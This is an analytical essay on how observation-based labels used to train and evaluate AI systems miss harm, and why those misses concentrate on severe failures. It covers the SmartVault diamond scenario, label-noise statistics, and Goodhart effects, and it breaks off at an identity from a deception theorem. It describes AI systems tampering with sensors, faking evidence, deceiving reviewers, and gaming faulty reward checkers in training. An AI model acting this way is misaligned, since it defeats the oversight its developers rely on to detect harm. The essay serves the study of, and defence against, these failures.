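# Why errors in observation-based labels concentrate on the most dangerous failures

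## Labels made from sensors and from looking back

Developers train and check AI systems with labels, which are judgments of whether a particular action did harm. They can seldom establish the facts directly, so they base the labels on sensors, automatic tests, or people who review what happened afterwards. One worry is that errors in these labels become more common as the acting system becomes more capable and the harm more serious, which would make the labels least reliable on the most dangerous failures.

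A developer needs labelled examples to train a model that predicts harm. Labels also steer training, since the developer rewards the plans labelled safe and rejects the others. Measuring how often a deployed system fails also requires someone to decide, case by case, what counts as a failure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, combines prediction and steering. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions serve as the reward in further training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the method's strong assumptions that human raters recognise good performance.

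A label can only use information that the labeller observes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by dividing the variables of a situation into observables, which a given party can access immediately, and latents, which that party can at best infer. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody measured the sunshine. The developers therefore cannot check an answer about sunshine against the actual sunshine, and the training signal cannot depend on it directly.

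An observation-based label is a verdict of "harmful" or "safe" that someone computes from observables. Ground truth is what happened, whether or not anyone observed it. A missed harm is a case labeled safe in which harm occurred, and a false alarm is a case labeled harmful in which no harm occurred.

Y is the ground truth (1 for harm, 0 for none), O is everything the labeller observes, and the label is some function f(O). If a harmful situation and a harmless one produce the same O, both get the same label, and one of those labels is wrong. The most accurate labeller chooses the more probable value of Y given O, which is also how Friedl and colleagues model an evaluator who gives an honest best guess. If 100 recordings look alike, and 98 come from safe outcomes and 2 from harmful ones, this labeller marks all 100 as safe, which is correct for 98 of them but misses both harmful ones.

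### Instruments, tests and people

The simplest labels come from instrument readings. An instrument records one quantity in one place, and the developer relies on that quantity to correlate with the outcome that matters. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a website that records how long users stay because it cannot record whether they are satisfied. It also imagines an AI that runs a power plant and buys and sells electricity instead of generating it. A meter on the outgoing line would not show where the current came from. Complete data can also be inadequate. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a human operator receives every point from a drone's laser range-finder but cannot interpret them.

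Developers often check software with automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The program's behaviour on all other inputs stays unobserved. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers and is tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The function ignores its second argument and doubles the first, so it passes both tests but would return 2 for 1 + 2.

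A hindsight label is an observation-based label that someone gives after an action, once its visible consequences have appeared. A human judge can weigh evidence that nobody thought to turn into a sensor or a test. But Roger and colleagues expect that overseers of AI systems will mostly have to reach a verdict in less than a week or so, and that they can settle only questions about concrete outcomes that are clear to humans. These limits rule out harm that appears slowly and work whose quality shows only at the end, such as research in which people recognise a full solution but judge the intermediate steps badly.

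### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known illustration of how such a label fails. In its thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, and therefore builds an AI to do it.

This AI is built around a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure, which can be pictured as brute force, then goes through a great many action sequences to find ones whose predicted videos are rated good, and the vault carries out what it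 finds.

A person can follow some action sequences, but many are too complex, and the person must judge those from the predicted video alone. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. In both cases the person judges the outcome favourably because the video shows a diamond on the pedestal, even though the real diamond is gone.

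In this set-up, the people judge a forecast before anything has happened. Waiting for the real footage would not have helped, because an accurate predictor has already shown them the same pictures. Its inventors call the scenario "a simplified caricature". It shows that people could miss a harm of this kind, but not how often they would.

Christiano and colleagues also built the scenario to ask how to extract information that a model has and its owner lacks, a problem their title calls "eliciting latent knowledge." The predictor must in some form have taken the doctoring into account to forecast what a doctored camera will show, so the information is somewhere inside the model. Their first proposal is to train a reporter, which is a model, or part of one, that answers questions about another model's predictions or the information inside it. In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output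 attached to the predictor's internal computation, and the owner would ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

Training a reporter requires questions with reliable answers. The developers could let an AI operate the vault that is weak enough for people to follow everything it does and for any interference with the camera to be obvious. Such cases form a trusted set, meaning they are simple enough that people are confident the labels match the ground truth. Roger and colleagues build trusted sets for their experiments. The one for their collection of short programs consists of functions of four lines or fewer, excluding incorrect functions that pass some of their tests. In practice, they expect trusted cases to come from the stage when a model still imitates human demonstrations, before reinforcement learning makes its behaviour hard to follow.

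Two different reporters can do equally well on a trusted set. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether a person would call it "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. On the trusted set, what people conclude is true, so the two reporters agree on every case and training does not favor the translator. If the labels contain mistakes, training can favor the simulator. In the case of the vault with the fake diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

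A human simulator is in effect a machine that produces observation-based labels in the labeller's place, so it misses whatever the labeller would have missed. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be human. They prove that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest reporter, even when all the feedback is correct.

### Tampering, faults and harm out of view

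Measurement tampering occurs when an agent changes what the measurements show instead of achieving the outcome they should measure, as happens with the SmartVault's camera. Roger and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that the agent subvert several measurements at once, and that the measurements be robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance.

Their simplest test bed is a vault written in a few lines of Python, as a list that at first contains an object named Diamond. Three measurements report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the code removes the diamond, leaves behind a rock of equal hardness, and rewrites the functions that report shine and description. All three measurements are then the same as if the diamond were still there. (They call this a "fake positive"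 because they use "positive" for a good outcome; in terms of harm it is a miss.) Because the vault is so artificial, the ground truth is exact, since after the code has run the list either contains a Diamond or does not. However, the researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so these data cannot show how often an AI with something to gain would attempt it.

Developers also worry about reward tampering, in which a system alters the reward function or the process that calculates the reward. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes this from measurement tampering, in which the system interferes with sensors or data collection. An agent that rewrites its reward may leave the sensors alone, in which case a label computed separately from the sensors' data can still be right.

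A sensor fault produces the same kind of wrong record without an agent causing it. In the weather example, the anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and from then on shows "no wind". Its errors are lopsided because it is wrong only when there is wind. But the errors would be the same whichever agent was acting, and a more skilled agent doesn't make the anemometer jam more often.

Harm can also go unrecorded when every instrument works. For example, the function that doubles its first argument left its tests intact, but nobody had written a test that would have exposed the error.

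In tampering, someone works to make the record look normal, whereas with a jammed instrument or a missing test, the record looks normal without anyone's effort. Tampering doesn't require interfering with the sensor itself. Christiano and colleagues list ways that footage of happy, healthy people could misrepresent the facts. The data may not come from the camera at all, or the camera may point at a moving picture. It may be filming automata, actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In the later cases the camera works properly, but as with a hacked data feed, someone has made the record look normal.

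Someone other than the AI under evaluation may tamper with the measurements, such as the robber in the vault. In a set of stories that Roger and colleagues generated about AIs with a profit target, outsiders sometimes try to make it seem that the AI has missed its target when it may have met it, which would produce a false alarm.

### What looking back adds

A labeller who waits gets further observations, O′, and the label becomes f(O, O′). This extra information cannot make the best possible label worse, and it improves that label wherever a harmful case and a harmless one look the same in O but different in O′.

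Collecting ratings after people learn the outcome can make a large difference. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' hidden features only by asking. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met the requirement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 in hindsight. The researchers also scored the outcomes, giving −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The average was −0.16, so on average these shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight,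 with an average outcome score of 0.43. The two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points in immediate ratings but by about one point in hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating depends on. An immediate rating depends on the shopper's forecast of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot can inflate by talking. A hindsight rating depends on an outcome that the chatbot's talk does not change. The study ensured this by having the experimenters reveal the true feature. This condition fails in the SmartVault, where the later evidence comes through a camera that the AI's actions can affect. The shopping result is therefore good evidence for the value of true information that comes late, but much weaker evidence for the value of waiting when the agent can influence the later evidence.

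Looking back was of limited use in this study because participants who bought nothing received no further information. A shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable television had no new information to use in the second rating. On the measure of real worth, that shopper scores 0, the same as one who was right not to buy.

In one variant of the thought experiment, the robber leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the theft. Anyone who labels the case after the rip gets it right. In another variant, the robber leaves no clue at any time, so O′ is the same with the theft as without it. Roger and colleagues distinguish the same two cases for tampering in general. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the conflicting footage reveals the attempt, but tampering that succeeds entirely leaves no trace. Sending a person to look inside the vault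 adds one more observation, but in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

Some actions also do their damage immediately, so even a correct hindsight label comes too late to prevent it. For these actions, Roger and colleagues suggest that the AI predict the measurements and that overseers judge the prediction before anyone carries out the action, which is how the SmartVault's owner already worked.

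## Random label noise and errors that depend on the case

Observation-based labels will sometimes be wrong. Their overall error rate is a poor measure of how much harm the errors do, because the same number of errors can be spread evenly over a data set or concentrated in one part of it. Statisticians therefore classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on.

Let x describe a case in every detail that could affect a labeller, including the light in the room and the length of the agent's record of actions. The miss probability m(x) is the chance that case x is labelled safe if it is harmful. The false-alarm probability a(x) is the chance that it is labelled harmful if it is safe. Four kinds of error differ in how these probabilities vary.

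| Kind of error | Miss and false-alarm probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | m(x) = a(x) = η for every case | A faulty database flips one verdict in twenty, whatever the verdict |
| Class-dependent | m(x) = m and a(x) = a, two constants | A network loses one harm alert in ten and never creates a false one |
| Case-dependent | m(x) or a(x) varies with features of the case | A camera records less at night, so reviewers miss more of the harm done then |
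| Agent-dependent | m(x) and a(x) are the same functions for every agent, but their averages differ because agents produce different cases | One agent works mostly at night and another by day |

### Errors at a constant rate

Uniform noise does the least damage to training. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why with a result from Angluin and Laird (1988). Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share R of cases, and labels flip with probability η. The classifier disagrees with a label when it is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)R, or when it is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − R). The total probability of disagreement is η + (1 − 2η)R.

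With η at 20%, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 26%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, but the better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, as it does for any η below one half. More data makes up for the smaller gap. In the bound that Diochnos gives for a finite set of classifiers, the number of examples that suffices grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so 20% noise requires about 2.8 times as many examples as no noise, and 40% noise requires 25 times as many.

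Random label noise is a bigger problem when the labels are used for counting. If 1% of cases are harmful and 5% of labels flip, 5.9% of cases are labeled "harmful". More data makes the 5.9% estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 1%, although anyone who knows the flip rate η can calculate the true share.

Reinforcement learning also tolerates a good deal of uniform noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on programming tasks and flipped test results at random, equally often in both directions, with new flips each time a task was repeated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, reports that flips of up to 15% left the best score within 2 points of a run without noise when they affected whole groups of attempts at the same task. Flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered the score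 by 3.0 to 4.7 points, so the tolerance depends on how the noise is applied.

Labels with class-dependent noise still carry information about the true class as long as m + a is below 1. At exactly 1, a harmful case is just as likely as a safe one to get the label "harmful". The jammed anemometer is at that limit, since it misses all wind (m = 1) and never reports wind that isn't there (a = 0).

Suppose labels miss a fraction m of harmful cases and wrongly mark a fraction a of safe cases as harmful. A case with probability p of being harmful then gets the label "harmful" with probability a + (1 − m − a)p. If m + a is below 1, this probability rises with p, so it still ranks cases in the right order. But the value of p above which a case is more likely than not to be labeled "harmful" can move away from 50%. For example, if the labels miss 60% of harmful cases and mark no safe cases as harmful,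 only 32% of the cases with an 80% chance of harm get the label "harmful", and a classifier trained on the raw labels would call those cases safe.

A developer who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the researchers rewarded 10% of wrong answers and withheld the reward from 20% of correct ones. One of their corrections replaces each reward r with (r − 0.1)/0.7, which turns a 1 into about 1.29 and a 0 into about −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0 on average. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with the correction scored close to models trained on clean rewards.

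*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when the noise rates are unknown, even a learner who knows how common each class is can identify the best classifier from noisy labels only if there are two classes and they are equally common. Harmful cases are seldom half of the total. The usual remedy is to measure the rates at anchor points, which are cases whose true class is certain. This is enough because the rates are the same everywhere. A trusted set could supply the anchor points.

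### Errors that depend on the case

*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) argues that real label noise depends on the input, although constant error rates are a convenient assumption. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced such noise by degrading images and having a panel of classifiers label them. As the contrast drops in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout fade until the silhouette could be a black cat. Stray pixels close the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it resembles an 8. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on some of these data sets in ways that they did not when fallible raters introduced errors at a comparable rate.

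The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of method. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method can remove the error using noisy labels alone. Their construction needs only three types of case. Two of them are anchor points, one always harmful and the other always safe. The third might be a kind of night-time recording, about which there are two possibilities:

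- Two thirds of the recordings show harmful cases, and the labels miss a quarter of those. The share labelled harmful is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.
- One third show harmful cases, and the labels raise a false alarm on a quarter of the safe ones. The share labelled harmful is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

The noisy labels look the same in both situations, no matter how many the developer collects. But the best verdict on these recordings is "harmful" in one situation and "safe" in the other, and one situation has twice as many truly harmful cases as the other. The anchor points do not help, because error rates measured there may not hold at night.

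Im and Grigas use this construction to show that, if ρ is an upper limit on m(x) + a(x), then for any learning method there is some situation in which its expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16. When ρ is one half, as in the example, this lower bound is about 3 percentage points, and more data does not reduce it. They also show that simply fitting the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as data accumulates. Without extra information, a better method could therefore improve on plain fitting by at most a constant factor.

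Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider an exception in which the probability of a flipped label, f(x), varies from case to case but is always below one half and does not depend on whether the true label is harmful or safe. Such noise never moves a case's probability of being labeled harmful across 50%, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones.

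This exception is of little help to someone guarding against serious harm, who would want an alarm at a probability much lower than 50%. If the right threshold on the true probability is t, the matching threshold on the noisy labels is t + f(x)(1 − 2t). For t = 1%, that is 10.8% where f(x) is 10%, and 30.4% where f(x) is 30%, so the developer would have to know f(x) for every case. Tampering also breaks the symmetry, because an agent that hides harm makes harmful cases look safe but does not make safe cases look harmful.

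Errors of this kind can be harmful even when they are few. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that label flips do the most damage when they create a false boundary far from the true one, and that accuracy can fall sharply at noise levels that would be tolerable if the flips were uniform or class-dependent. Flips near the true boundary do less damage because they affect cases that were hard to classify anyway.

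In reinforcement learning, the model can also learn to produce the cases on which the label errs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker into which they had built particular faults. Moderate random errors slowed the training but barely affected the final result. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with the exact checker. Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" did less harm, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the models could put the word in front of sound working. (Egashira and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive". In terms of harm it is a miss.)

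Corrections that assume constant error rates do not work for errors that depend on the case. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reference answers were wrong because they came from the model's own mistakes. A correction designed for class-dependent noise failed even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

A count is easier to correct than a classifier. If people establish the truth for a random sample of the cases, they can estimate the average miss and false-alarm rates. Those averages are enough to correct the total, however much m(x) and a(x) vary from case to case, but they apply only to the mix of cases in the sample.

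### Errors that depend on the agent

The sensitivity of the labels can change with a new agent, even when the camera and reviewers stay the same, because the new agent may do harm under different conditions. Suppose the labels catch 90% of the harm done by day and 40% of the harm done at night, and raise no false alarms. A developer measures the labels on an agent that does 80% of its harm by day, and finds a sensitivity of 80%. The next agent does 80% of its harm at night, so the sensitivity falls to 50%. If this agent does harm in 2% of its episodes, the labels record harm in only 1%, and dividing by the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 1.25%.

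Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, analyse this problem for language models that judge whether other models completed a task. The judge is not told which agent it is grading, but its error rates still differ between agents because it reads records of their actions, and those records differ. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. They call this share "sensitivity", but a success judged a failure is closer to a false alarm than to a missed harm. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

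In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates left estimated success rates off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. The corrected scores never ranked the agents in the right order in 250 runs.

Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, meaning that a test or record has different error rates in the groups a study compares. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives an example in which diagnostic codes caught 93% of hepatitis C infections among non-White patients and 74% among White patients. Even if the infection were equally common in both groups, the codes would catch about a quarter more of the true infections among non-White patients. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) therefore require error rates that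 carry over to the population under study, with separate rates for each group where they differ.

*A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines misclassification as nondifferential if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the error rates are the same across groups. The blind judge meets this condition if one compares records of the same type, but not if one compares agents overall. So the developer could in principle correct the score separately for each type of record.

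Estimating error rates for each type of case takes many reliable labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated records into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 expert labels, the types that met this requirement covered an average of 21% of the new agent's records. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%. For the remaining records, the developer must assume error rates or check the new agent's own cases.

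### Weighting the misses by their harm

The miss rate counts every harmful case equally, whether the harm was a scratch or a death. To account for severity, let h be the severity of a harmful case in some unit of harm, and let m be its probability of being missed. The harm-weighted miss rate is the share of total harm in cases labelled safe. In expectation, this is E[hm]/E[h], where both averages are over the harmful cases.

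Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same cases, and its definition is Cov(h, m) = E[hm] − E[h]E[m]. Solving for E[hm] and dividing by E[h] gives

harm-weighted miss rate = E[m] + Cov(h, m)/E[h].

The first term is the ordinary miss rate. The second is positive if more serious cases are more likely to be missed, and negative if they are less likely to be. Under uniform or class-dependent noise, m is a constant, so the covariance is zero and the harm-weighted rate equals the ordinary miss rate. Case-dependent errors can make the harm-weighted rate higher or lower than the ordinary one.

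Suppose an agent completes 100,000 episodes, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the harmful episodes, 990 have a severity of 1 and 10 have a severity of 1,000, for a total of 10,990 units of harm. The labels miss 10 of the minor cases and 8 of the severe ones, and mark no harmless episodes as harmful.

With 18 errors in 100,000 labels, the accuracy is 99.982%. The miss rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%, but the missed cases contain 10 × 1 + 8 × 1,000 = 8,010 units of harm, which is 73% of the total. Eighteen misses spread at random over the harmful cases would contain about 198 units on average. In the identity, the first term contributes 1.8 percentage points. The mean severity is 10.99 and the covariance is about 7.81, so the second term contributes 7.81/10.99, or about 71 percentage points.

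A label with lower accuracy and a higher miss rate can still miss much less of the harm. One that missed 100 minor cases and no severe ones would have an accuracy of 99.9% and a miss rate of 10%, but it would miss less than 1% of the harm, and its covariance would be negative.

The result depends on the chosen severity scale. If the severe cases were only 100 times as bad as the minor ones, the same 18 misses would account for 41% of the harm, and at 10 times as bad they would account for 8%. The covariance has little effect when severities are similar, but a few cases can make up most of the total when severities span several orders of magnitude.

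The same algebra applies to error that depends on the agent. Let w be how many times more common a type of harmful case is with the new agent than with the old one. The change in the average miss rate equals the covariance between w and the miss rate for each type, as Ameur and colleagues show for a judge's sensitivity. In the day-and-night example, w is 1/4 for daytime harm and 4 for night-time harm, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%. Replacing w with h/E[h] gives the harm-weighted formula. The harm-weighted miss rate is therefore how often the labels would miss harm if each case appeared in proportion to its severity.

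The identity holds arithmetically for any labels, but it does not determine the sign of the covariance. The sign depends on whether the factors that make a harm severe also make it hard to observe.

### Two hard cases

Some systematic errors do little damage. A camera that never picks up scratches on the furniture errs predictably, but the harm it misses is trivial. An error can also depend strongly on the case without misleading the training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines automatic tests for short programming tasks that, on certain tasks, reliably accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these faults inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Unlike the models that learned to write "python", these models apparently found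 no way to exploit the faults. The error still harmed measurement, because it made the count of successes too high.

The opposite case is a random error that happens to fall on a grave harm. If the 18 misses in the example had fallen at random, about 83% of the time they would include no severe cases, and the missed harm would be 18 units. In the remaining 17%, they would include at least one, and the missed harm would exceed 1,000 units. The average of 198 units is far from both outcomes. A random miss that falls on a severe case is still uniform or class-dependent, because the definitions concern the probability of a miss before it happens, and that probability was the same for the severe case as for the minor ones.

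One missed catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that labels tend to fail on severe cases, but missing eight out of ten is strong evidence, since 18 random misses would include that many severe cases less than once in a trillion times. Labelling the same case again can also help to distinguish random errors from errors that depend on the case. If each labelling had an independent 1.8% chance of error, a second one would almost certainly catch the harm, whereas if the harm was missed because the camera doesn't work at night, labelling the same footage again will miss it again.

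## Why selecting plans by their labels collects the errors

In the day-and-night example, the miss rate changed because one agent happened to work at night. A developer can cause the same kind of shift by using labels to choose which plans an AI carries out. A plan may get a good label because it is good or because the label is wrong, and selecting plans with good labels picks both kinds. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI becoming more capable.

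Christiano and colleagues give figures for the SmartVault that make the effect easy to calculate, although they use them for a check that might tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe 2% of the time.

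Out of 10,000 possible plans, these chances give 100 that protect the diamond, 100 that fake the picture, and 9,800 that visibly lose it. A reviewer who goes by the picture is wrong only about the 100 fakes, so the labels are 99% accurate. The miss rate is also low, at 100 out of 9,900 harmful plans, or about 1%. But the vault searches for a plan that looks safe instead of carrying out a random one. Of the 200 plans that look safe, half are fakes.

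All the plans that the vault carries out have the label "safe", so the miss rate among them is 100%. Any harm they do is missed unless someone later relabels the outcome using evidence that the first label lacked. Selecting plans by label changes the mix of plans but not the miss probability m(x) of each plan.

Christiano and colleagues remark that 1% is unrealistically high for random actions, but the problem remains at lower rates. If one plan in a million protects the diamond and one in a million fakes the picture, the labels are 99.9999% accurate, yet half of the plans that look safe are fakes. If a share g of plans protect the diamond and a share t fake the picture, accuracy is 1 − t and the share of fakes among the plans that look safe is t/(g + t). A harder task lowers g. If g falls to 0.1% and t stays at 1%, accuracy remains 99% but the share of fakes rises to 91%.

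The example also includes a harmless-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. Of the plans with X, 49% tamper. If another 1% protect the diamond, half of the plans with X look safe, which is 25 times the rate for plans in general, but 98% of those safe-looking plans tamper. A search that learns which features go with good labels would therefore favour X, even if it had no representation of tampering.

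### Keeping the answer that passes

Developers often have a language model produce many answers to a question and keep one that an automatic checker accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) writes α for the chance that an answer is correct and ε for the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

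(The paper calls these "false positives", but in terms of harm they are misses.) Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. With this same checker, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model gets half of its answers right, 8% if it gets a tenth right, and 91% if it gets one in a thousand right.

The researchers tested this by grouping problems by how many attempts the model needed to get an answer past the checker. Human experts then regraded a random sample of the accepted answers. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts, and language models used as judges underestimated that share.

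Uniform noise badly damages selection, though it does little damage to training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics problems 32 times. An answer picked at random was right 20.9% of the time. Selecting with a perfect checker raised this to 77.2%, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped, and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. A checker that used only the format of the answers did no better than chance.

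Hard problems account for much of the loss. If one answer in 32 is right and 10% of verdicts flip, about three of the 31 wrong answers pass on average. A random choice among the answers that pass is right only about 27% of the time.

The results a system accepts can also influence what it generates next. *NOVA* (2026) models this in an AI system that searches for new knowledge over many rounds. If the checker's error rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter the accepted set faster than genuine new ones. Suppose a round produces 10 genuine new results and 990 invalid ones, and the checker accepts all the genuine results and 1% of the invalid ones. About half of the accepted results are then invalid, as in the vault example.

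### When the label is a score

Many labels are scores, so the size of their errors matters as well as the number. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is a plan's true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent. A plan with a larger X is more likely to pass any given threshold, so the plans that pass have a higher average X than plans in general. Their scores are too high on average, even if the errors average zero over all plans.

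Even so, selecting for higher scores can still find better plans on average. If V and X both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread, a plan that scores 6 has an average true value of 3, and one that scores 12 has an average true value of 6. The average gap between score and true value also doubles, from 3 to 6.

The outcome can be very different if the error has a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential: e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Kwa and colleagues consider a selector that picks at random from the plans scoring above a threshold t. With V and X independent and V of finite mean, they prove two results:

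- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows. The selected plans end up no better than average.
- If the tail of X is so light that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit.

The bad outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart" after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For the SmartVault, "no better than average" would mean losing the diamond, since 99% of plans lose it.

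An invented example shows how true value can rise at first and then collapse. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's score equals its true value, except that one plan in a thousand, regardless of its true value, involves faking the evidence and gets 100 extra points.

| Plans must score above | Fakes among the plans that pass | Average true value of the plans that pass |
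|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.001 |

Each step up removes genuine plans and leaves the fakes. (Strictly, an error that is always 100 does not have a heavy tail. At thresholds around 100, the search would begin to sort the fakes by their true value. With a truly heavy tail, there would always be larger errors further out.)

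Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which predict human ratings, and found that their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They take this as a sign that the error is light-tailed. This is reassuring about ratings of ordinary text, but less so about a sensor that an action can disable, because a single such action may produce a perfect reading even when the outcome is the worst possible.

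The assumption that error and value are independent is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. It also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which optimising the score too far does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error determines which form occurs.

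### Reviewers who see part of what happened

Writing the score as U = V + X leaves open where X comes from. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive it from what a reviewer cannot see. A run of the agent is a sequence of states s with true value G(s). The reviewer sees only the observations O(s) and forms a belief B about which runs could have produced them. The run's apparent value is the average over that belief:

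G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s)).

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the average true value of the policy's runs, and J_obs(π) is their average apparent value. Lang and colleagues show that if the same states always produce the same observations, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

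They split the reviewer's mistake about a run into an overestimation error, E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and an underestimation error, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages over the runs of a policy. Two definitions compare a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference. The policy looks better, and reviewers overrate it more.
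- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻ and J are both lower than for the reference. Reviewers underrate the policy less, but it does worse in fact.

Now let π* be a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value, and π_obs one that is best by apparent value but not by true value. The theorem is that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. It follows from an identity that holds for every policy:

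J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

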